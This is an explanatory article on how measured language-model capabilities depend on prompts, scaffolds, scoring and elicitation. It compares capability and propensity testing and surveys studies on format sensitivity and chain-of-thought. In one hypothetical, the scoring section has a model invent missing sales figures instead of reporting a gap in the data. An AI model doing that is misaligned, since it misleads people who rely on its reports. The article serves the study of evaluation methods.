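# How measured AI capabilities depend on context, and whether capabilities are more stable than propensities

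## What a capability score measures, and the claim that capabilities are stable

An AI model's capabilities are what it can do on a task, and its propensities are what it tends to do when several behaviours are open to it. For example, a large language model may be able to write a convincing scam email but refuse almost every time someone asks for one. Developers, government institutes and independent testers try to measure both properties, mostly by giving a model a large set of tasks or situations and counting how often it succeeds or behaves in a given way. The results help developers decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add.

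Capability scores change when testers change the layout of a question or let a model work for longer, and some abilities have been discovered only after a model's release. People who work with these results still often assume that capabilities are more stable than propensities. On this view, a new prompt, new tools or further training may change how a model behaves but not what it can do. Capabilities may indeed be more stable, but the impression of stability could also come from how they are scored. Testers often score a capability by the best result they can get from a model and a propensity by its average behaviour, and the best result found so far cannot go down.

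### How a task becomes a score

Suppose an online shop has a file of 4,000 lines, one for each order or refund, and a tester asks a model how much money the shop took in March after refunds. The correct answer is 48,210.50 euros, and the model either finds it or doesn't. Before the model sees the file, the tester has to make several choices about the test, and each can change the result even though the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns input into output) stay the same.

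One file would prove little, so the tester prepares a hundred and must choose how hard to make them. A set of mostly 50-line files will probably give a higher score than a set of 4,000-line files, though the tester could call either set "bookkeeping".

The tester also writes the prompt, the text that the model receives, and decides whether it explains that refunds appear as negative amounts and whether it asks for a bare number. The prompt can also include few-shot examples before the question. Here, these would be a few other shop files with their correct totals, which show the model what kind of answer is accepted.

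The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. Without a scaffold, the model has to add up hundreds of amounts by writing out the arithmetic as text, and one mistake makes the total wrong. With a scaffold that can run code, the model can write a ten-line program to do the sum, and if the program fails, it can read the error message and try again.

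The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write on a task before the tester stops it. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The file is 80,000 tokens long at 20 tokens a line, so a model with a budget of 50,000 and no tools runs out before reaching the end. The same budget is plenty for a model that can use a program to read the file. How much the budget matters therefore depends on the scaffold.

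Suppose next that a model gets a certain file right on three tries out of ten. Its single-attempt rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is 30%. The tester could instead report a best-of-k score, also written pass@k, which RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* defines as the probability that at least one of k samples solves the problem. If the tries are independent, pass@10 is about 97%, and both figures are correct for the same model on the same file.

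Finally, the tester has to choose how to mark the answers. A program that looks for the exact string "48210.50" will reject "€48,210.50". A second language model acting as judge would probably accept it, and might also accept "roughly 48,000". For multiple-choice questions, RLHF Book explains that the tester can either compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, without a written answer, or let the model write and then extract its choice from the text. Extraction is closer to real use, but the software that picks out the answer has had bugs.

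The context is everything outside the weights that can change a model's output, such as the prompt, examples, tools, budget and feedback. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of public AI institutes, adds other choices, including how long the model reasons before it answers, how much randomness goes into its output, whether its safeguards are on, and which company hosts it. NAAIMES warns that two hosts may serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities", since they may allow different lengths of input or compress the weights. The right settings depend on the purpose. An evaluator testing whether one prompt suits a particular model should hold prompts and settings constant, while an evaluator who wants to know what a model is capable of has to find the conditions that suit it.

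That search for the conditions under which a model performs best is called elicitation. (NAAIMES uses the word more loosely, for tuning the conditions to whatever level of performance the test is about.) The tester changes something, runs the tasks again and records what helped. NAAIMES advises testers to split the tasks into separate sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported score only. Otherwise the tester may choose settings that happen to fit the final questions, which would inflate the score.

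The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the best score the same model could reach with more elicitation. If the shop model scores 30% without tools and 90% once it can run code, the gap in the first test was at least 60 percentage points. The exact gap is unknown because nobody knows the model's best possible score. For that reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound, which real-world use may exceed by a wide margin. *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, instead describes tests for dangerous capabilities as giving upper bounds. The two descriptions are compatible if the upper bound is what testers try to find and the lower bound is the best score they manage to elicit.

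### "Can" and "tends to"

Capability usually means what a model can do, and propensity means what it tends to do. *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, says that capability evaluations ask whether a model "can" do something, while alignment evaluations ask whether it "wants" to, meaning whether it has a tendency to do it. The guide gives the example of a very powerful model that might be capable of creating new viral pandemics but never do so in practice. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses nearly the same wording, contrasting what a system can do with what it "tends" to do.

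More of a capability is always better for performance, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurements on this difference. One of its examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. A model that is too risk-averse takes the $10, and one that is too risk-seeking takes the 1% chance of $500. The researchers kept the questions easy so that a wrong choice would reflect the model's propensity rather than a lack of skill.

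CeSIA's *Dangerous Propensity Evaluations* also recommends, in more general terms, that every option in a propensity test be within the model's capabilities. This can be difficult to ensure. Truthfulness, for example, requires both knowing the facts and reporting them honestly, so a model can become more truthful just by learning more.

Testers also intervene more in capability tests than in propensity tests. Success on the shop file is better than failure, so a capability tester can keep rewriting the prompt and adding tools until the score stops rising. A propensity tester mostly observes which behaviour appears across varied situations, and CeSIA warns that testers can easily end up measuring what they accidentally prompted for. Tailoring the prompt until the wanted result appears is therefore good practice in a capability test, but it would invalidate many propensity tests.

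### The capability-robustness assumption

The capability-robustness assumption is the claim that capabilities persist across prompts, tools and fine-tuning while propensities shift. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller body of examples. The assumption combines three claims, which could be true or false independently of one another:

- Stability across prompts. A model that can do a task under one sensible wording, layout or set of few-shot examples can also do it under others.
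- Stability across scaffolds and budgets. Better tools or a larger token budget may change how far a model gets, but the ability underneath stays the same.
- Stability across fine-tuning. Training a model to behave differently, for instance to refuse more requests, leaves its abilities intact.

For each of them, the assumption is also that propensities do shift under the same change. Fine-tuning differs from the rest because it alters the weights, while prompts, scaffolds and budgets are all context. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, makes the same distinction when it divides "post-training enhancements" into methods that modify a model's weights and methods that change how people use it.

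The most explicit published version concerns tools and access. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, uses the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities available to an AI system, such as an internet connection. A system's contextual capabilities are what it could do with the affordances it currently has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain. The paper suggests that GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could use a web browser to find a calculator. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any hypothetical set of affordances. The paper says that systems with greater affordances "have constant absolute capabilities but greater contextual and reachable capabilities".

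This constancy follows from the definition of absolute capabilities, though it sounds like the assumption that capabilities are stable. If absolute capabilities already cover every imaginable set of tools, providing another tool cannot add to them, and no experiment could show otherwise. A test score comes from a particular set of tools on a particular day, so it reflects contextual capability, which does change on this account. The framework also treats scaffolding less consistently than the quoted sentence suggests. Sharkey and colleagues list scaffolding among the affordances, which do not change absolute capabilities, but they also count scaffolding prompts as part of the system and write that systems with and without them have different capability profiles. Their example is a model that cannot carry out cyberattacks on its own but gains that ability when its system prompt (the standing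 instructions placed before a user's message) contains the documentation for attack software. They expect training to affect capabilities of every kind.

Stability across prompts is also part of the definition of a capability in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026). There, a model has a capability only if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays above a baseline and withstands minor changes of wording. Capabilities in this sense are therefore stable under small changes by definition. This definition requires a separate category, "latent" capabilities, for those that the right prompt or an intervention in the model's internal workings can bring out.

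Research on fine-tuning tends to start from the assumption that capabilities are stable. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) represents fine-tuning as a transformation applied on top of a capability the model already has, a premise that experiments then have to support. *Do capabilities generalize across propensities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the assumption more openly. It concerns inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model under a prompt that asks for some bad behaviour, then drop the prompt when they deploy the model. They hope the bad behaviour will go with the prompt and the skills from training will remain. The post identifies this as a condition for the technique to work and tests it.

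Elsewhere, the assumption is mostly implicit. *PropensityBench* may hint at it in calling for a move from "static capability audits" to "dynamic propensity assessments", though the adjectives describe the tests and perhaps nothing more. The assumption that propensities vary has firmer support. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted the propensities of six families of models in both directions and measured how far they moved. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* describes doing this with system prompts, on a scale from -3 to +3. These results don't show whether capabilities would remain stable under equally strong attempts to change them.

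### Two ways of keeping score

Under the maximum convention, a tester credits a model with its best result under any of the conditions tried, while under the average convention, the tester reports how often something happens across all of them. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) argues for the maximum on the grounds that capability tests often aim at an upper bound, which requires eliciting "maximal rather than average capabilities". For propensities, testers usually report the average. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that current tests of bias, toxicity or flattery mostly report aggregate rates.

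A tester asks a model for the total in the shop file, using ten differently worded prompts, and the model gets it right under two of them. The tester also gives it a file with a week of orders missing, again with ten prompts, and under two of them the model makes up the missing figures instead of reporting the gap. A colleague repeats both tests with ten other prompts, and both counts rise from two to five. By the usual scoring, the capability has not changed, because the model could find the total before and still can, while the propensity to invent figures has risen from 20% to 50%. But both counts rose by the same amount, so if the scoring conventions were swapped, the capability score would have risen instead.

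The rival explanation is that capabilities only seem more stable than propensities because people compare a maximum for capabilities with an average for propensities, and a maximum hides most of the variation across contexts. The maximum can still change. A new scaffold may let a model solve tasks that no prompt could get it to solve, and fine-tuning could in principle destroy an ability.

Practice is also more mixed than the two conventions suggest. Ordinary benchmarks, the standard sets of questions behind most published comparisons of models, report average accuracy. CeSIA adds that capability tests without a safety purpose often use only as much elicitation as the model will get in everyday use. Apollo Research explains that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour, can establish that a behaviour exists without estimating how often it would occur in real use.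 So evaluators often measure capability by average performance and harmful behaviour by the worst case. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) also describes this pattern, although it treats both capabilities and propensities as stable dispositions.

The mixture makes it possible to test the rival explanation, that scoring accounts for the whole difference in stability. If it does, average scores on ordinary capability benchmarks should vary with context about as much as average rates of behaviour do, and a harmful behaviour that red-teamers have elicited once should look as persistent as any capability. If capabilities are more stable, their averages should vary less than those of propensities when testers make the same changes to both.

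## Prompt formatting: the large swings reported in 2023 and the retest of 2025

Two prompts can differ in layout but not in meaning, as when one uses "Answer:" and the other "ANSWER -". *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between such layouts. If a model's ability really changed that much with punctuation, it would be hard to defend the claim that capabilities are stable across prompts. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argued that most of this kind of variation comes from how testers mark the answers. The retest explains most of the variation it examined in average scores, but some of the 2023 variation probably arose in the models themselves.

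### Equivalent formats with very different scores

Sclar and colleagues treated a prompt format as a template made of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. They wrote a grammar, or set of rules, for building these templates and counted two formats as equivalent if they differed only in capitalization, separators, spacing or the numbering of answer options. "Passage: … Answer: …" could therefore become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …", but not "Text: … Reply: …", because a synonym might change the meaning.

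The study used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks. Nineteen were multiple choice, and the rest asked the model to classify a text. Each prompt had an instruction, one or five solved examples and a new question. Within each task, the examples and their order stayed the same, since order can also affect scores. The models were LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning (further training on following instructions), and GPT-3.5.

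The spread for a model on a task is its accuracy under the best format minus its accuracy under the worst. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was the 76 points already mentioned. Ten formats give only a lower bound on the spread, because an eleventh might do better or worse than all of them. For the more expensive models, the researchers drew 320 formats per task and used an algorithm to choose which to test further, first to find the best format and then the worst. LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, compared with 6.4 and 56.2 for GPT-3.5.

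Most of these figures come from probability ranking, which compares the probabilities of the valid answers without a written reply. The alternative was prefix matching, where the model's written reply has to begin with the correct answer. (GPT-3.5 had to be marked this way, as its developer did not release the full probabilities.) The two methods can disagree about which format is better. In one task, the model reads a passage and says which of four kinds of stereotype it concerns:

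| | With colons | Without colons |
|---|---|---|
| First line | `passage:[text]` | `passage [text]` |
| Second line | `answer:` | `answer` |
| Accuracy by probability ranking | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy by prefix matching | 61.2% | 33.2% |

Removing two colons raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% under one method and almost halved it under the other. Random guessing among four equally common labels would give 25%, so the 4.3% score suggests that the colons biased the model towards particular wrong labels. A tester who counts only a model's best result would record 82.6% and could ignore the bad format.

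### Why bigger models and more examples did not remove the effect

The spread remained large for bigger models, for the instruction-tuned Falcon, and for prompts with more examples. On LLaMA-2-70B, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 29 points with one solved example and at least 31 points with five.

Sclar and colleagues found a possible reason inside LLaMA-2-7B. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of ten formats a prompt had used from the model's internal state just before it produced its first word. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks they analysed, and tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart also tended to have larger spreads. Extra examples repeat the same format, so they may strengthen its effect on the model's internal state instead of weakening it.

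Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, seem at first to contradict this, since they found that a single solved example nearly always makes a model less sensitive to its prompt. Their index doesn't use correctness at all. They give a model N versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, collect its replies, y₁ to y_N, and calculate how much the probability of each reply would change under the other versions:

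$$d_{ij} = \frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i) - \log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

Here L_j is the length of reply y_j in tokens. The index is the average of d_ij over all pairs of different versions. An index of zero means that changing the prompt does not change the probabilities. A model that gives a different wrong answer every time has a spread of zero, because its accuracy is always zero, but it would have a high index.

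On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, Llama-2-7B's sensitivity index for changes of template fell from 1.12 with no examples to 0.51 with one and 0.48 with two. This is consistent with the results of Sclar and colleagues, who always gave at least one example, because the first example helps a lot and later ones add little. The kind of instruction tuning also matters. Chatterjee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on FLAN, a dataset with many multiple-choice questions in varied templates, and its index without examples was 0.23, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary chat version. Tuning may therefore help mainly when it includes varied layouts. Larger models were not always less sensitive, as the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo was more sensitive on MMLU than the 1-billion version.

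The best format also differs from model to model, so ranking models on the same prompt may favor one of them. Sclar and colleagues found that when one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reported that models trained on single templates had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets.

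When Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B, a model that led by at least two points under one format trailed by at least two points under another about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both the lead and the deficit were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so more questions would not have settled which model was better. They recommend reporting a range of scores over several formats.

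### How marking can create a swing

Hua and colleagues tested seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of their six benchmarks were multiple choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) and three asked for free text (NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA). They wrote 12 templates for each benchmark. The multiple-choice templates differed in the wording of the instruction. Eight labelled the options with letters and four with numbers, and some prescribed a sentence for the answer, such as "I have chosen option [choice]".

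They then marked the answers in two ways. The first used the usual automatic rules, including log-likelihood scoring (also called probability ranking). The second gave a language model the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and had it judge whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

Log-likelihood scoring can give a model different scores under two templates even when the model would choose the same option in both. Suppose the correct option is B and the template requires replies in the form "I have chosen option B". A model that follows the instruction will give "I" a probability of, say, 99.9% as the first word. If the scoring program compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D at that position, it might find perhaps 0.04% for A and 0.03% for B. It then records A and marks the model wrong, although the model would have gone on to write "option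 B". With a template that ends in "Answer:", the same model might put most of its probability on B as the first word and be marked correct.

Matching rules for written answers have a similar weakness. The usual score for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, counts overlapping words, so "Fifty years" gets half credit when the reference answer is "50 years".

Marking the same replies in two ways isolates the effect of the marking. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) did this in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* after finding a fault in their own test. Five small models averaged 79.6% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, under ordinary prompts. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average fell to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The marking program had looked for the correct letter at the start of the reply or of its last line, but the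 replies tended to open with words like "Let" or "Looking" and give the answer as part of a sentence. A program that searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" gave an average of 75.5%, so the 61-point difference between the two scores came entirely from the marking.

Sometimes the prompt format does change a model's output, though perhaps not its answer. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) asked four models for answers in five formats, including JSON, a strict format for exchanging data between programs. The JSON prompt forbade extra markup, but Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with the marks that usually surround a block of code. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and measured accuracy was 0.7%. This failure to follow an instruction would matter to someone whose software needs JSON, but it is poor evidence about whether Phi-4 knew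 the answers. Qwen-2.5-72B complied almost every time, and its accuracy varied by an average of only 2.4 points across the five formats.

### What remains when a judge looks at the meaning

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, Hua and colleagues found an average of 90.3% and a standard deviation of half a point. (They also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which cannot be right: with 12 scores and that standard deviation, the range can be at most about 2.5 points.)

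The ranking of the four open models on ARC-Challenge also became much steadier. The average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the template still had a large effect on how these models ranked. On MATH, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave nearly the same stability as a language model judge.

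Hua and colleagues also had three students mark 3,600 of the answers by hand, and the students' verdicts closely matched the judge's. By the students' marks, 73% of questions were answered either correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. The share was 86% on ARC-Challenge but only 52% on GPQA Diamond, where Gemma-2 answered nearly half of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. The models ran without random sampling, so randomness does not explain these differences, although the MATH templates also used different solved examples. Gemma-2 was probably close to guessing on many of the GPQA questions, in which case a small change to the prompt could make its answer right or wrong.

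Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. That is fair for average scores, since gains on some questions offset losses on others, but 27% of questions is a lot for someone who needs the answer to one particular question.

Hua and colleagues also tested models from the generation that Sclar and colleagues had used. Switching from the automatic rule to the judge cut the standard deviation of Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores across reworded prompts from 14.1 points to 1.8, and raised its average from 37% to 56%. They conclude that this kind of variability has always been an artifact of marking.

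This does not fully explain the 2023 results. Hua and colleagues tested reworded instructions on a chat model, and did not rerun the punctuation changes of Sclar and colleagues. The 2023 prompts also contained solved examples that showed the answer where the scoring program would look, so replies like "I have chosen option B" should have caused far fewer scoring errors. The probabilities that LLaMA-2 gave to the valid answers also shifted with the layout.

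Scoring plays a larger part in the 2023 results that used prefix matching. Accuracy under a format correlated strongly with the share of replies that matched any valid option, at 0.64 to 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models and above 0.93 for the Falcon models. Many of the lost points must therefore come from replies that the scoring program could not match to an option, regardless of their content.

### Newer models

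Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5, the latter with minimal reasoning, alongside six open models. The table shows how average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks moved, in percentage points, for the two commercial models and the smallest Llama:

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
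|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 78.6% | 74.0% | 43.5% |
| Five quotation marks at each end | −1.9 | −0.8 | −21.6 |
| Five spaces at each end | +1.5 | +0.8 | −3.6 |
| Five blank lines at each end | +1.0 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| Typing errors | −4.3 | −9.3 | −9.3 |
| Different sentence structure | −0.4 | −5.7 | +1.8 |

Padding that lowered the small model's score by more than 20 points barely affected the two large ones. Typing errors did more harm, but the test was harsh, since each word had a 50% chance of being misspelled. Some of GPT-5's losses may also be marking errors, because the grading program accepted only a letter inside a special tag. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude's average loss across typing errors, missing small words and extra spaces fell only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

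Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers came from the same question getting different results under different versions of the prompt, rather than from some questions being harder than others. This share was more than a quarter for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. These figures are upper limits on the prompt's effect, because each prompt ran only once and some answers might have changed if the same prompt had been run again.

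Later models look similarly steady on average. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Pro on multiple-choice law questions. Accuracy varied by 0.5 to 3.7 points across five phrasings, and by at most 2.7 points when the option labels changed.

Rewriting the content of a question can lower accuracy more than changing its format. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling the premises of a logic puzzle changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, but fully rewriting them lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. Some of the rewriting turned statements around, for example from "A is in front of B" to "B is behind A". The answer stays the same, but the puzzle arguably needs an extra step of reasoning, so it may be slightly harder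 as well as differently worded.

Small models still react strongly to some changes in prompt layout. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the sentence to be classified, all five of their main models lost 6 to 47 points of accuracy on the two benchmarks that use single sentences. They suggest that a model may then treat the sentence as text to continue, but they did not test this explanation.

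Individual answers are less stable than averages, even in recent models. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which chooses from a list of options. Reversing the order of the options changed 12% to 23% of its decisions, depending on the task. The model always gives the same decision when it receives an identical request, so the new order must have caused these changes.

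The average score can stay the same despite such changes. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly both before and after the researchers relabelled the options, but five of its correct answers became wrong and five wrong ones became correct.

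## Worked examples and reasoning instructions: a standard leaderboard rerun with better prompts

Besides layout, prompts can differ in whether they show the model solved examples and whether they tell it to reason before it answers. Public leaderboards often give every model the same plain prompt, with neither examples nor reasoning instructions. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reran seven benchmarks from one such leaderboard with better prompts. Scores rose by about 6 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the models changed on five of the seven. Most of the gain came from asking models to reason step by step, which many newer ones do without being asked.

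### Early results with examples and reasoning

The order of the examples in a prompt could determine whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 models seemed able to do a task at all. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave these models four short reviews labelled positive or negative and asked them to label new ones. Of the 24 possible orders, some gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. With most of the bad orders, the model gave far too many reviews the same label. Good orders did not carry over between models. For example, one order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version.

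The effect is smaller in more recent tests. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models and found that accuracy varied by a standard deviation of about 2 points when the examples were reordered, and by only slightly more when they were all replaced. The tasks were mostly different from those of 2021, and the only commercial model was the small GPT-5 nano, which was no steadier than average.

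Instructions to reason had an even larger effect than the order of examples. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so it can use each step to work out the next. Researchers first used examples that showed the steps. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that one sentence was enough. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then asked it for the final answer. With a version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems.

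Accuracy on MultiArith depended heavily on the wording. Adding only "Let's think" gave 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing. Eight solved examples gave 33.8% with only the answers and 93.0% with the steps included. The model could evidently do most of these problems, but only when the prompt got it to write out its working.

The sentence did not help on everyday common-sense questions. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a review of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, similarly found large gains in maths and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

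### The leaderboard rerun

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a Stanford framework that runs many models on many benchmarks under fixed conditions. Aali and colleagues used three of its general benchmarks (GSM8K, GPQA, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU) and four medical ones. The medical tasks included calculating a value from a patient's notes, finding errors in clinical text, and answering exam questions. They tested four commercial models and two with public weights, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B.

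The researchers compared HELM's usual prompt, which has no examples and does not ask for reasoning, with four prompts built in DSPy, software that treats a prompt as a form with blanks for the instruction and the examples. The simplest was HELM's instruction in DSPy's layout, and another added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The other two were generated by the optimisers BFRS and MIPROv2.

To choose examples, BFRS first runs the model on training questions with known answers. Whenever the model gets one right, BFRS saves the question and the model's reply as a possible example. It then draws random sets of up to three examples, tries each set on a separate group of up to 100 validation questions, and keeps the set with the highest score. In this study, each search included 16 such trials.

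MIPROv2 chooses the instruction as well as the examples. A language model proposes instructions from a summary of the dataset, some possible examples and the results of earlier trials. The optimiser then uses the scores so far to estimate which combinations of instruction and examples are promising, tests one, and updates its estimate. It ran 13 trials. Neither optimiser had access to the test questions.

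The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | HELM prompt | DSPy layout only | Step-by-step | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
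| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

Each model's best prompt raised its score above the one it got with HELM's prompt, by amounts ranging from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B. The average gain for the four commercial models was about 4 points. Choosing the best prompt by its test score inflates these figures, but the step-by-step prompt alone raised the six-model average from 60.5% to 66.2%, so the inflation is small.

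Among the four commercial models, the order changed on three benchmarks. The changes are not equally convincing:

- On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude by 0.8 points under HELM's prompt and trailed it by 2.2 under the best prompts. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the two models may be equally good.
- On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini to 6.5 points ahead.
- On MedCalc-Bench, the medical calculation test, o3 Mini's lead of 13 points over Claude turned into a deficit of 0.6. That is a tie, but the disappearance of such a large lead matters more than which model came first.

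HELM gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 Mini the same prompt on MedCalc-Bench, but the prompt probably put Claude at a disadvantage because it didn't ask for working. OpenAI trained o3 Mini to reason before it answers, so it did the working anyway, while Claude ran without its reasoning mode. Better prompts raised Claude's score from 21.0% to 35.3%, but o3 Mini's only from 34.0% to 34.7%.

Aali and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning made models less sensitive to the rest of the prompt. Once a prompt asked for reasoning, the optimisers' changes to instructions and examples added only 0.1 points to the average. To check this, they removed only the reasoning request from the optimised prompts on MedCalc-Bench. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% across three prompts without reasoning, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With reasoning, it averaged 21.7%, and the standard deviation fell to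 1.0. GPT-4o showed a similar but smaller effect.

This evidence comes from two models on one benchmark, and the larger set of results includes a clear exception, which shows that a prompt can still lower a model's score when the model is reasoning. Llama 3.3 scored 68.5% on MMLU-Pro with the plain step-by-step prompt and 56.5% with MIPROv2's prompt, which also asked for reasoning. MIPROv2 had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for that benchmark, so it may have selected a poor prompt that happened to do well on a few questions.

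HELM uses simple prompts on purpose, because the goal was models that work without "model-specific incantations". But a fixed, plain prompt leaves an elicitation gap when it is used to measure capability. For Qwen3 4B, the gap hid that the model could match Llama 3.3 on MMLU-Pro with less than a tenth of the parameters.

### Do newer models still need to be told to reason?

In 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School published *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, part of their *Prompting Science* series. They asked each question 25 times, with and without an instruction to reason. The instruction helped models that do not reason by default, which tend to be older or smaller, and did almost nothing for dedicated reasoning models. Another report in the series tested threatening models and offering them tips. This greatly changed accuracy on some questions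 but hardly changed the averages.

The decline could mean that newer models no longer need to write out their reasoning, or that they write it out whether or not anyone asks. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, separated these explanations by measuring the gain from reasoning against two kinds of direct answer. For the first, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For the second, they forced it to do so by writing the opening of the answer for it and stopping it after 16 tokens.

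Many models did not follow the request. On GSM8K, the 29 open models in the main test gave answers longer than 16 tokens 43% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. About two thirds of the long answers on the maths benchmarks contained reasoning, and most of the others only added text such as a restatement of the question.

The most accurate model in the study, the commercial Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, gave long answers to 79% of questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, even when asked to answer directly. Instructing it to reason improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over requesting direct answers and by 16.0 points over forcing them by starting its reply. Some models answer differently when someone else has begun their reply, so the 16 points may not be due to reasoning alone. Still, the model clearly gained from written reasoning,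 and a comparison with only the requested answers would have missed most of the benefit.

The Wharton result therefore suggests that users can usually leave out the instruction, but it does not show that reasoning has become less useful to the models. They now reason without being told to, probably because their training data contains so much worked reasoning.

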